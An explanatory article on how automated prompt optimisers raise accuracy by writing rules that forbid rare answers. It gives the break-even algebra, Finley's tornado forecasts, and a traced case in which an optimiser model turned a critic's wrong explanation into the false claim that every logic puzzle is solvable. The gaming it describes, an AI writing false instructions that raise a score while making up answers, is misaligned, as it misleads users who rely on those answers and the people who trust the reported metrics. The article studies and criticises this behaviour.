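# How automated prompt optimisers game accuracy by suppressing rare answers

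## Prompt optimisers, rare answers and gamed scores

An automated prompt optimiser is a program that repeatedly rewrites a language model's instructions (its prompt) and keeps the versions that score better on questions with known answers. The score is usually accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. When one of the allowed answers is correct for only a few questions, the optimiser can settle on an instruction that forbids that answer. The model then gets those few questions wrong, but its accuracy can still rise because it no longer gives the rare answer by mistake on other questions.

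Suppose a property firm uses a language model to report whether leases allow pets. The model can answer "yes", "no" or, if the lease doesn't mention pets, "unknown". Of 100 test leases, 60 allow pets, 35 forbid them and 5 don't mention them. The model wrongly answers "unknown" for 12 leases that do settle the question, usually in an awkwardly worded clause. An optimiser working on this prompt might add the line "Every lease settles the question, so never answer 'unknown'." This is false, but if it makes the model work through the awkward clauses, the firm gains up to 12 correct answers and loses at most 5. The score goes up, but the model now makes up a pet policy for every lease that doesn't have one.

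"Unknown" is a minority answer here, meaning an allowed answer that is correct for only a small share of examples. The added line is a suppression rule, an instruction that forbids or strongly discourages a minority answer regardless of the evidence.

### How a prompt optimiser works

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect a model's accuracy, and people are not good at guessing which ones will. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, tested the model PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It scored 34.0% with no instruction, 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", and 80.2% with a line their optimiser had found, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." It scored 58.8% with a wordier version of the step-by-step line, which an earlier optimiser had picked out as an improvement for a different model. Such an ordering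 is hard to predict, so searching by score is attractive. Searching over prompts also requires no access to the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training, which many companies do not release.

Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, state the problem that all these programs share. The task model, M, follows the prompt and answers the questions, and a function, f, scores each answer. The aim is to find the prompt p with the highest average of f(M(p, x)) over the examples x in an evaluation set. If the score is accuracy, f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Optimisers can't try every possible prompt, so they approximate the best one through rounds of rewriting and selection.

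In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each of two sets of 200 reasoning problems into 30 for training, 50 for validation and 120 for the final test. They started from a plain seed prompt, along the lines of "Answer the given multiple choice question."

In each round, the task model answers a small batch of training questions, three in these experiments, using the current prompt. Its weights never change. The answers are then scored, most simply by comparing each one with an answer key. Some systems instead use a critic, a language model that grades the answers and can be wrong.

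The graded answers then go to the optimiser model, the language model that reads feedback and writes new prompts. The same model can do both jobs, and Melcer and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout. In many systems, a model first writes out how the answer should have been different, and then how the prompt should change to produce that answer. Researchers call this written feedback a textual gradient, after the numerical gradient that gives the direction in which to adjust a network's weights during training. For the leases, it might read "the model gives up too early on indirect wording". The optimiser model then rewrites the prompt accordingly.

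Under naive selection, the rewritten prompt immediately replaces the old one. Under validated selection, the program tries one or more rewrites on the validation questions, which were not used for feedback, and adopts the best one only if it beats the current prompt. Melcer and colleagues tried three rewrites per batch in their validated runs and stopped after ten batches, one pass through the training questions.

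At the end, the researcher runs the surviving prompt on the test questions, which the optimiser has never used. This catches prompts that did well on the validation set by luck. It does little against a suppression rule, because test and validation questions normally come from the same pool. The rare answer is therefore about equally rare in both sets, and forbidding it raises accuracy on both.

### From APE to GEPA

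The optimisers differ mostly in how they come up with new prompts. APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer) is the oldest of the six relevant here. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) showed a model a few questions with their answers, had it guess instructions that could have produced those answers, and kept the guess that scored best.

ProTeGi added criticism of the prompt the following year. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) had a model read a few of a prompt's errors, describe what was wrong with the prompt and edit it accordingly. The best few versions went through to the next round. OPRO, by Yang and colleagues, gives the optimiser model a list of earlier prompts with their accuracies and asks for a better one. The request can be as blunt as "generate a new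 instruction that achieves a higher accuracy".

Later optimisers worked on systems of linked model calls as well as single prompts. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) passes written criticism backwards from the evaluation to the output and from the output to the prompt, imitating the way neural networks learn. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, which builds a stock of candidate instructions and worked examples, then uses a statistical model of past scores to choose which combinations to try. MIPROv2 is its successor in DSPy, a software library for building programs out of language-model calls.

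*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent of the six. Its optimiser model reads a full record of how the task model handled a few questions, along with the scores and any written feedback, and proposes a revised prompt. GEPA also keeps a varied pool of prompts, each the best so far on at least one validation question. A prompt that handles rare cases well could stay in that pool for a long time, but the program still returns the prompt with the best average score at the end.

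APE, ProTeGi and OPRO are now mainly of historical interest or used as baselines. *From Errors to Rules* (Cui, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) tested several optimisers on eight text-classification tasks. MIPROv2 averaged 85.7% accuracy, GEPA 85.4% and APE 82.2%. The paper reported ProTeGi separately, partly because it needs much more computing, and described OPRO without running it. TextGrad was still a comparison method in *PrefPO* (2026). On this evidence, MIPROv2, GEPA and TextGrad are the optimisers to keep in mind, though research baselines are only a rough guide to what companies use.

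The optimiser models have probably changed more than the loop around them. The winning prompts that Yang and colleagues list from 2023 are single sentences. Melcer and colleagues observe that recent models write a fairly complex prompt at the first step, and one of the GEPA prompts that Agrawal and colleagues print grew from a single line into a long set of instructions with headings. A one-line prohibition is easy to miss in a prompt that long.

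### What accuracy leaves out

The prevalence of a class is the share of examples for which it is the correct answer. "Unknown" has a prevalence of 5% among the leases. A confusion matrix shows how the model answered examples of each class, with a row for each correct answer and a column for each answer the model gave. The table below shows the matrices for the overcautious seed prompt and the prompt with the suppression rule. The figures are invented and are based on the assumption that the rule works as well as possible on the common cases.

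| Correct answer | Seed prompt: "yes" | "no" | "unknown" | With the rule: "yes" | "no" | "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (60 leases) | 52 | 0 | 8 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| No (35 leases) | 0 | 31 | 4 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Unknown (5 leases) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Accuracy is the sum of the cells where the model's answer matches the correct one, divided by the number of examples. With the seed prompt, the model gets 52 + 31 + 4 = 87 right, or 87%. With the prompt that includes the rule, it gets 60 + 35 + 0 = 95 right, or 95%.

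Recall, calculated along a row, is the share of examples of one class that the model answers correctly. For "unknown", it drops from 80% (4 out of 5) to zero. Precision, calculated down a column, is the share of times a given answer is correct when the model uses it. Under the seed prompt, the model said "unknown" sixteen times and was right four times, a precision of 25%. Under the rule, it never says "unknown", so precision is undefined.

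A little algebra connects these quantities. Accuracy equals the sum, over all classes, of prevalence times recall:

accuracy = 0.60 × recall("yes") + 0.35 × recall("no") + 0.05 × recall("unknown")

Getting every silent lease wrong can therefore lower accuracy by at most five percentage points, however good the model used to be at spotting them. Any classifier that never gives the rare answer can likewise reach 95% on a test with 95 common cases and 5 rare ones. If there are only two classes, a program that prints the common label every time, without reading the input, also scores 95%.

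This matters because optimisers commonly use accuracy as their score. Ramnath and colleagues describe task accuracy as the most widespread source of feedback in the field, and Cui and colleagues define their optimisation target as accuracy. Pryzant and colleagues are an exception and optimised F1, which combines precision and recall. Scores that give each class equal weight, such as balanced accuracy and macro-F1, have been available all along. The bias towards common answers also predates the current methods. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) reported that all the optimised prompts it examined tended to over-predict the majority class.

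### Gaming without intent

Raising accuracy with a false instruction is an example of a wider problem that AI researchers call specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gave what has become the standard definition, behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Victoria Krakovna had been collecting cases since April 2018 in the post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which restricts the term to behaviour that is clearly a hack and leaves out solutions that are merely poor.

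One of their examples is a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it learned to flip the red block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification, not the learning algorithm, which earned the reward as it was defined. They add that a better algorithm may find loopholes that a weaker one would miss, so careful specification becomes more important as algorithms improve.

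Whether a suppression rule counts as gaming depends on what the person who chose the score wanted. If the property firm does not care about silent leases, "never answer 'unknown'" is a crude but acceptable way to get more of the others right. If the firm allowed "unknown" because a made-up pet policy could cause a dispute with a tenant, the rule defeats the purpose of having the option. Accuracy is 95% in both cases. Krakovna and colleagues concede that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum and that they have no objective way to separate welcome ones from unwelcome ones. Still, including an answer among the allowed options is fairly good evidence that someone wanted the model to use it when it is correct.

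A system can game a score without any part of it intending to cheat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, which copy candidate solutions, vary them at random and keep the ones that score best. These algorithms have no foresight or intentions, yet they often exploit badly chosen scores. In one case, researchers wanted to repair a faulty sorting program and scored each candidate by whether its output was in order. The search produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the test did not count as out of order.

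Another anecdote is closer to the rare-answer trick. Simulated creatures were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but the experimenters had presented the two in strict alternation. The networks that evolved ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. They scored well by exploiting a regularity in the test data, much as a suppression rule exploits the rarity of silent leases.

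Unlike these programs, prompt optimisers use a language model to write the variations, so a suppression rule may come with a plausible reason ("every lease settles the question"). Validated selection compares only the scores of two prompts and keeps the higher-scoring one, so a false rule can survive if it raises the score.

In December 2025, Melcer and colleagues introduced the term *prevalence hacking* for raising a score with a suppression rule that exploits an answer's rarity. They had found such a rule in one of their best prompts for a set of logic puzzles. Theirs is so far the only case that anyone has traced from start to finish.

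## When forbidding a rare answer raises accuracy

Whether a suppression rule raises accuracy depends on how the task model used the rare answer beforehand, not only on the answer's rarity. If a model seldom says "unknown" and is usually right when it does, a ban removes those correct answers and corrects few errors.

### The break-even condition

Take a test on which the correct answer to each question is "yes", "no" or "unknown", and call a question answerable if its correct answer is "yes" or "no". Five quantities describe the task model:

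- π is the prevalence of "unknown", so 1 − π is the share of answerable questions.
- r is the model's recall on "unknown".
- f is the share of answerable questions to which it wrongly replies "unknown".
- a is its accuracy on the other answerable questions, where it commits to "yes" or "no".
- g is its chance of being right on the questions counted in f if it has to commit on those as well.

While the model may still say "unknown",

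accuracy = πr + (1 − π)(1 − f)a

Under a ban, it gets every "unknown" question wrong, so the first term disappears. It keeps its earlier correct answers on the answerable questions and adds a fraction g of the ones it used to avoid:

accuracy = (1 − π)[(1 − f)a + fg]

The term (1 − π)(1 − f)a appears in both lines and cancels, so a plays no part in the comparison. The ban pays when

(1 − π)fg > πr

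The left side is the share of all questions that go from a needless "unknown" to a correct answer, and the right side is the share that go from a correct "unknown" to a wrong answer.

The same condition is easier to use when stated in terms of precision. If a share P of the model's "unknown" answers is correct, then for every 100 of them the ban loses 100P right answers and gains 100(1 − P)g. The ban raises accuracy when P is below g/(1 + g). For a model that can only guess at random between "yes" and "no", g is 0.5 and the threshold is one third. In a task with only two classes, g is 1, because the other answer is right whenever the rare one is wrong, and the threshold is one half.

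Tornado forecasting provides an early example of the two-class case. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" in the spring of 1884 and got 96.6% of them right. After Finley published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Finley had forecast a tornado 100 times and been right 28 times, a precision of 28%. Changing those 100 forecasts to "no tornado" would have lost 28 correct forecasts and gained 72.

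The logic puzzles in the one traced case of prevalence hacking look similar. Melcer and colleagues report that "unknown" was uncommon there and that the model was usually wrong when it gave that answer. This puts precision below one half, but they give no figure for precision or for g. With more than one answer left to choose from, the threshold is also below one half unless the model always commits correctly. Their description therefore makes it likely that banning "unknown" would raise accuracy, but isn't enough to prove it from the formula.

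The algebra assumes that the model obeys the ban and that the ban doesn't change a. If the model ignores the ban at random, the gain and the loss shrink in the same proportion, so the condition stays the same. If it ignores the ban mainly when a question is plainly unanswerable, it keeps some of its correct "unknown" answers and the condition is easier to meet. The second assumption can fail if a prompt that forbids "unknown" also tells the model to work more carefully. Any accuracy this adds on other questions is unrelated to the rare answer.

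### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, let π = 0.1, r = 0.8, f = 0.3, a = 0.9 and g = 0.5. This model recognises most unanswerable questions but wrongly treats three in ten answerable ones as unanswerable. When forced to answer those "yes" or "no", it is right half the time. The table shows its answers to 2,000 questions, with its wrong definite answers split evenly between "yes" and "no".

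| Correct answer | Without the ban: "yes" | "no" | "unknown" | With the ban: "yes" | "no" | "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (900 questions) | 567 | 63 | 270 | 702 | 198 | 0 |
| No (900 questions) | 63 | 567 | 270 | 198 | 702 | 0 |
| Unknown (200 questions) | 20 | 20 | 160 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Without the ban, the model gets 567 + 567 + 160 = 1,294 questions right, or 64.7%. With the ban, it gets 702 + 702 = 1,404 right, or 70.2%. Recall on "unknown" falls from 80% to zero, and balanced accuracy (the average of the three recalls) falls from 68.7% to 52%. Without the ban, the model said "unknown" 700 times and was right 160 times, a precision of 23%, which is below the threshold of one third.

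Accuracy rises only because the model now guesses at random on 540 questions it used to leave open, not because it has become better at anything. The guesses add 270 correct answers, more than the 160 lost to the ban. The number of wrong definite answers also rises, from 166 to 596. Someone who relies on the model's "yes" and "no" is worse off, because 87% of those answers were right without the ban and only 70% are right with it.

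Setting the two sides of the condition equal gives the break-even prevalence, above which the ban stops paying:

π = fg/(fg + r) = 0.15/0.95 ≈ 15.8%

If "unknown" were correct for 25% of questions and the model behaved as before, its accuracy would be 67.3% without the ban and 58.5% with it. For Finley's tornado forecasts, the break-even point is about 4.5%. Tornadoes occurred in only 1.8% of cases, so saying "no tornado" every time would have been more accurate than his forecasts.

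Rare answers are vulnerable because banning them can raise accuracy even when the model overuses them only slightly. With r still at 0.8 and g at 0.5, a ban at 10% prevalence raises accuracy only if the model wrongly says "unknown" on more than about 18% of answerable questions, which is a high rate. At 1% prevalence, the threshold falls to 1.6%, which a model could exceed while being careful by most standards.

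Break-even prevalence is only a rough guide, because r, f and g may change when the mix of questions does. Webb and Ting raised this objection against a family of methods that hold such rates fixed. Fawcett and Flach replied that the criticism was overstated, but agreed that testing the assumption is good advice. The worry seems reasonable for leases. A landlord whose leases more often omit pets may also write vaguer pet clauses when including them, which would raise f along with π.

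### The best answer when mistakes differ in cost

Maximising accuracy is the same as minimising 0–1 loss, which counts 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule from decision theory, which is to estimate the probability of each class for the example in hand and then choose the answer with the lowest expected loss. Under 0–1 loss, that answer is the most probable class. If a lease has a 40% chance of allowing pets, a 25% chance of forbidding them and a 35% chance of being silent, the best answer is "yes", although it is more likely to be wrong than right. If the chances are 35%, 20% and 45%, the best answer is "unknown".

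Elkan also notes that an answer can be dropped without loss if some other single answer does at least as well whatever the truth is. Under 0–1 loss, "unknown" doesn't meet this condition, because it is the only answer with zero loss when the lease doesn't contain the information. Accuracy therefore gives no reason in principle to rule out "unknown" in advance, and a ban raises accuracy only because the model was using the option badly.

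When some errors do more harm than others, the best answer need not be the most probable one. In Elkan's example, it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment even if it is probably legitimate. For the 2,000 questions above, suppose that a needless "unknown" carries a penalty of 1, because someone has to look up the answer, and that a wrong "yes" or "no" carries a penalty of k. The total penalty is 540 + 166k without the ban and 596k with it. The ban raises accuracy by 5.5 points, but it also raises the total penalty if k exceeds 540/430, or about 1.26.

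The example of the 100 leases is more favourable to the ban, because the model there resolved every awkward clause correctly once it had to. The ban removed 12 needless "unknown" answers but raised the number of wrong definite answers from one to five, so the break-even value of k is 3. A property firm could well decide that a made-up pet policy is more than three times as bad as a second look at a lease.

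For two classes, Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, express the trade-off as a graph of the hit rate (recall on the rare class) against the false-alarm rate. A complete ban sits at the corner where both rates are zero. The expected cost of a point on this graph depends on prevalence and on the cost of each kind of error. Using the rare answer beats never using it if

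r/f > [(1 − π)/π] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

In one of their scenarios, common cases outnumber rare ones by five to one. A classifier with r = 0.8 and f = 0.3 has an r/f ratio of about 2.7. If the two errors are equally bad, the ratio would have to exceed 5 for the alarms to do more good than harm, so it is better never to raise the alarm. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be in fraud detection, the ratio has to exceed only 0.2, and the same classifier's alarms are well worth having.

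This problem is familiar to people who study classifiers. Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998), in *The Case against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, concluded from results with standard algorithms and benchmarks that comparing classifiers by accuracy raised serious concerns. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found that accuracy was still the most common measure for two-class classifiers at the two conferences that weren't about health. They argue that accuracy is meaningful only when error costs are balanced, prevalence is stable and the people affected agree on the trade-offs. The same conditions apply to prompt optimisers that maximise accuracy.

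### Has the optimiser only learned the base rate?

A sceptic could argue that this isn't hacking, because "Unknown" is seldom correct and the optimiser has found a way to tell the model so. Any good forecaster, on this view, takes base rates into account.

A base rate is legitimate information, and a model that answers "unknown" too freely needs some of it. But a forecaster combines the base rate with the evidence. Bayes' theorem does this by multiplying the odds given by the base rate by how many times more often the evidence turns up when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Silent leases make up 5% of the property firm's pile, so the starting odds are 1 to 19. Suppose the model searches a lease and finds no mention of animals, which happens 50 times as often with silent leases as with the rest. The odds become 50 to 19, a probability of about 72% that the lease is silent. If half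 of all leases were silent, the probability would be 98%. The low base rate makes "unknown" harder to justify, but the evidence here is strong enough to justify it.

Forbidding an answer amounts to setting its base rate to zero, so its probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. Researchers who adjust classifiers for base rates take care to avoid this. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) estimates the base rates implicit in an untrained model's answers by averaging its predicted probabilities over a set of examples. It then smooths the result so that a class the model never predicts does not get a base rate of zero.

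Using the evidence can also produce higher accuracy than the ban. In the worked example, the model answered "unknown" to 700 questions. A better prompt might separate the 200 where it had checked every possibility from the 500 where it had given up early. Suppose "unknown" was correct for 130 of the first group and 30 of the second. If the model kept "unknown" for the first group and gave a definite answer to the rest, it would get 130 + 235 = 365 of the 700 right, compared with 270 under the full ban. Overall accuracy would be 75% instead of 70.2%, and recall on "unknown" would be 65% instead of zero.

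For example, Murphy's breakdown by month shows that 8 of Finley's 10 tornado forecasts came true in the eight-hour forecasts for May. Keeping those 10 and replacing all the others with "no tornado" would have given 2,758 correct forecasts, six more than the total ban. Ten forecasts picked with hindsight are weak evidence of Finley's skill in May, but they illustrate how a blanket rule removes an answer's correct uses along with its incorrect ones.

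An optimiser may not be able to find a prompt that discourages only the wrong "unknown" answers. Melcer and colleagues found that softer, more truthful instructions, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown", tended to score lower. The task model often followed them incompletely and gave up early. If that is typical, banning "unknown" may be the best remedy an optimiser can find for the model's habit of giving up early. A ban is still a poor substitute for knowing how often "unknown" is correct, and it works only under the conditions in which the optimiser tested it.

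Those conditions can be quite arbitrary. Melcer and colleagues took their puzzles from *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a benchmark whose makers took 40 puzzles from an existing collection and created 160 of a new kind, in which people vouch for one another in circles and a person's honesty can remain unknown. They used fewer of the older puzzles because those were easier. The frequency of "unknown" on this test therefore depends partly on how hard its makers wanted it to be. There is no natural population of logic puzzles for that frequency to match, so an optimiser that learns it has learned a fact about the test.

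Test sets can differ from real use in the other direction too. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers of many medical scores deliberately train them on more balanced classes than doctors will encounter. Users can correct for such a difference with a formula that Elkan derives, but only if the model reports probabilities. If the firm has only "yes" or "no" answers and later learns that 30% of a new batch of leases are silent, it still won't know which ones.

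*MASH-Bench* (2026) found a related limit in classifiers that rate the risk of mass shootings. On one data source, the classifiers never correctly identified a case in the highest risk class. The researchers then reweighted the predicted probabilities using the true share of each class, which nobody would know in practice. Recall for that class stayed at zero because the probabilities contained no information that separated high-risk cases from the others.

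The instruction "Every lease settles the question" is also false, because about one lease in twenty doesn't mention pets. A model that accepts it has a reason to read permission for a dog into a clause about noise, and a colleague who finds it in the prompt a year later may assume the firm once checked it. The firm could give the model the true base rate instead: "About one lease in twenty doesn't mention pets, and you have been saying 'unknown' too often." If it wants a definite answer every time, it can ask for one without a false claim: "If the lease is silent, give the answer you think more likely." This may not push the model to search as hard as the false instruction does, and its effect on accuracy would need testing.

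### When a ban is legitimate

The simplest legitimate case is when "unknown" can't be correct. For example, the firm's software may already send silent leases to a member of staff, and the option may be left over from an earlier prompt. Then π is zero in use, the ban causes no errors, and "every lease settles the question" is true of the leases the model receives. The test set should also leave out silent leases, or the score will include leases the model no longer handles.

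A ban on "unknown" is also reasonable when that answer is possible but useless. Elkan's test applies again here, and requires some definite answer to be at least as good as "unknown" whatever the truth is. A quiz that gives no credit for "unknown" and deducts no marks for errors passes this test. Few business uses do, because a wrong answer usually causes some trouble that leaving the question open would not.

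In the remaining case, the owner wants as many right answers as possible and considers all mistakes equally bad. A ban serves that aim if prevalence in use stays safely below the break-even point, though in the worked example the owner must accept 430 more false answers to get 110 more correct ones.

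## A traced case: the logic-puzzle prompt that rejected "unknown"

Melcer and colleagues found their suppression rule while working on Web of Lies, a set of 200 logic puzzles in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. Everyone in a puzzle either always tells the truth or always lies. The solver is given what these people say about one another and, usually, whether one of them is honest. For each of three people, the solver then answers "yes" (tells the truth), "no" (lies) or "unknown".

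Most people's honesty can be worked out through a chain of deductions. If the puzzle states that Carl lies, and Ben says Carl tells the truth, then Ben is lying too. If Ann says Ben lies, she is telling the truth. The chain fails when people refer only to each other. If Dora and Ed each say the other tells the truth, and no other statement involves them, they could both be honest or both be liars, so "unknown" is the right answer for each. A model may also write "unknown" because it failed to complete a long chain, and the word alone doesn't show which reason applies.

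"Unknown" may never be the correct answer for some of the puzzles. *LiveBench* (2024), the benchmark that supplied the 40 older puzzles, gives a sample that allows only "yes" and "no". If the other 39 have the same format, a ban on "unknown" can't cause errors on those 40, which are a fifth of the set. Melcer and colleagues don't report how many answers in the whole set are "unknown".

### The set-up of the run

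The prompt came from a run that combined a critic with validated selection. The critic, task model and optimiser model were all Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The critic read each puzzle and the task model's answer, wrote an assessment and gave a score from 0 to 100. It had no answer key, so it had to work out whether each answer was right.

A second optimiser compared the critic's assessments with the correct answers and rewrote the critic's prompt to make its later assessments more accurate. The program also used the correct answers to the 50 validation puzzles to choose between rewrites of the task model's prompt. But the optimiser model wrote those rewrites from the critic's assessments, without seeing the correct answers.

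The charts for the main Web of Lies experiments run only to about 30% accuracy, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed most puzzles even with an optimised prompt. A critic built on the same model will often fail to identify the right answer too.

### How a wrong explanation became a rule

The rule came from a batch of three puzzles in which the task model answered "unknown" for everyone. In one, about Raymond, Murphy and Sima, the model made some correct deductions and then stopped on the grounds that there were "too many variables and not enough constraints".

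The critic gave this answer zero. It wrote that the puzzle contained enough information to settle all three cases and that the correct answer was "yes, yes, yes". It listed deductions the task model had left unfinished but didn't complete them. It couldn't have done so for all three people, because one person's honesty really was indeterminate. That person may have been Murphy, since the critic criticised the task model for not resolving what Murphy and Melody said about each other, and such a pair of statements can be impossible to resolve.

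The critic was probably right to give a zero. With one indeterminate person among the three, the correct answer contains one "unknown" and two definite words, so three "unknown"s are also wrong by the answer key. The critic's mistake was in its explanation, which the optimiser model went on to use. Comparing the critic's score with the key would not have exposed this mistake.

The optimiser model next wrote feedback on the three answers, using the puzzles and the assessments. Its instructions were to discuss only how to improve those answers. It correctly noted that the task model gave up too easily, and sensibly recommended answering "unknown" only after confirming that the information was insufficient. But it also claimed that the puzzles "were designed to have unique solutions", generalising about the whole task from three assessments, at least one of which was wrong.

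The optimiser model used this feedback to write eight recommendations for the prompt. Six concerned method, such as building truth tables and checking a solution against every statement. The other two, first and sixth on the list, were to emphasise that the puzzles have definitive answers and to warn explicitly against concluding "unknown" too soon.

In the last step, it rewrote the prompt into seven numbered sections and a closing reminder. The third section opened with a call for persistence, followed by the line "These puzzles are designed to have definitive answers - avoid concluding 'unknown' prematurely". A false statement about Raymond, Murphy and Sima had become a general rule for every truth-teller puzzle the task model would receive.

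### Two iterations later

Melcer and colleagues traced the high-scoring prompt back two iterations and found this earlier version. The instructions against "unknown" were much stronger in the high-scoring prompt.

| Subject | First version | Two iterations later |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the puzzles have answers | "designed to have definitive answers" | "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers" |
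| Being tempted to say "unknown" | "a sign you need to dig deeper" | "a STRONG SIGNAL that you need to dig deeper" |
| The people in the question | "ensure you have definitive answers (not 'unknown')" | "you MUST determine their status" |
| The exception | "unless you have exhaustively explored all logical approaches" | "unless you have exhaustively explored ALL logical approaches and combinations" |

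The message also appears in other parts of the later prompt. In the first version, the seventh section covered managing complex puzzles and did not mention "unknown". In the later version, it covers breaking through apparent dead ends and ends with the claim that the people in the question "ALWAYS have determinable truth values". The first section now also requires the task model to determine whether those people are honest.

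Melcer and colleagues print the feedback behind the first version but not the feedback behind the later changes. More wrong assessments may have driven those changes, or the optimiser model may simply have made an existing instruction more emphatic.

Both versions allow "unknown" after an exhaustive search, so a literal reading would preserve the correct uses of the answer. The later prompt also describes the right test, which is to assume first that a person tells the truth and then that the person lies. If neither assumption leads to a contradiction, the person's honesty is indeterminate, but the prompt covers only the case in which one assumption fails. A task model that finds no contradiction either way is left with the instruction to keep looking.

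The exception is also hard to satisfy. Fifteen people can be honest or dishonest in 32,768 combinations, and the task model had at most 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer. It could have ruled out most combinations by deduction, but it could rarely have shown that it had checked them all. The exception also conflicts with the statement that the people in the question can always be determined. In practice the prompt strongly discourages "unknown" whatever the evidence, so it counts as a suppression rule. Melcer and colleagues say that it effectively bans the answer.

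### Which part of the prompt mattered

To find out why this prompt did so well, Melcer and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see which matter. They divided the prompt into eight sections, presumably the seven numbered ones and the closing reminder. They tried each section on its own, then the whole prompt with each section left out in turn. They ran each of these 16 variants on the 120 test puzzles five times.

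The third section of the prompt affected accuracy. Melcer and colleagues attribute this to its instruction never to give the minority answer, so they describe the section as a form of prevalence hacking.

The ablation can't establish that on its own, because removing the whole third section removes both the pressure to commit to an answer and the advice on how to search. The section discourages "unknown", but most of its dozen bullet points are search instructions, such as reviewing all the statements at a dead end, following each branch separately, and looking for longer chains of implications. A task model that follows this advice may solve more puzzles by reasoning better.

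The second section also asks for an exhaustive approach, with truth tables and tests of both possibilities, but it doesn't discourage "unknown". If better searching explained everything, I would expect this section to matter too, but Melcer and colleagues don't single it out. They don't single out the closing reminder either, which consists almost entirely of pressure to reach definite answers. This isn't enough evidence to identify one cause, but the third section may have worked because it combined that pressure with specific things to try.

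The tests that left out one section are also hard to interpret. Removing the third section still leaves two claims elsewhere in the prompt that the answers can always be determined. The task model may therefore have kept avoiding "unknown", in which case these tests understate the effect of the ban. A cleaner experiment would delete only the false claims in one test and only the search instructions in another.

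### What happened when the optimiser saw the answers

Melcer and colleagues also ran the optimiser on Web of Lies with direct evaluation, in which a fixed template replaces the critic and shows the optimiser model the question, the task model's answer and the correct answer. For the puzzle about Raymond, Murphy and Sima, the correct answer would have included an "unknown", so the optimiser model would have been very unlikely to infer from that batch that every puzzle has a definitive solution.

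These runs typically produced the softer, more truthful instructions that the task model tended to follow only in part. Their lower scores support the prevalence-hacking explanation better than the ablation does, because both kinds of prompt asked for more searching and the kind that denied the need for "unknown" scored higher. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the false claim.

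Melcer and colleagues' p-value for Web of Lies implies that every run with the scoring critic beat every run with direct evaluation, though they don't draw this conclusion. With validated selection, they ran the optimiser five times with each method and compared the results using a permutation test, which shuffles the scores between the two groups and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. There are 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.0079, which is the value they report.

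Melcer and colleagues report this only tentatively, because it missed their significance threshold of 0.00625, which was corrected for the number of comparisons. With five runs on each side, no difference could have met that threshold. The critic's advantage on this task therefore looks more solid than the missed threshold suggests. It also extends beyond the run that produced the traced prompt, though Melcer and colleagues don't report whether the other four runs produced similar rules.

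The critic's advantage depended on selection. When each rewrite replaced the old prompt automatically, critic-based runs did worse than direct ones (p = 0.0010, 30 runs each). A critic that gives false explanations therefore does not generally lead to better prompts than direct rewriting. It may produce more extreme prompts, most of them harmful, from which validation can select the occasional one that scores well.

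### Was it the ban or better reasoning?

Recall for each answer would largely settle this. If the gain came from the ban, the task model should rarely have answered "unknown" when that was correct under the new prompt, and its wrong definite answers should have become more common. If the gain came from better searching, recall on "unknown" should have held steady or risen, because a model that tests both assumptions can confirm that both are possible. Melcer and colleagues report neither recall for each answer nor how often the task model wrote "unknown" with and without the third section. The length of the task model's answers would also help, since a model that searches more thoroughly should normally write more.

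Guessing, rather than better reasoning, could account for some of the gain. A puzzle normally counts as correct only if all three words are right. If the task model replaces three "unknown"s with random choices between "yes" and "no", it has a one in eight chance of solving a puzzle with three definite answers. Suppose, for illustration, that it used to write three "unknown"s for 60 of the 120 test puzzles, and that 48 of those had three definite answers. Guessing would solve about six of those 48 and raise accuracy by five percentage points. The ban would not lower accuracy on the other 12 if each had at least one definite answer, because three "unknown"s were already wrong there. Five points is a sizeable gain on a task where scores stay below about 30%.

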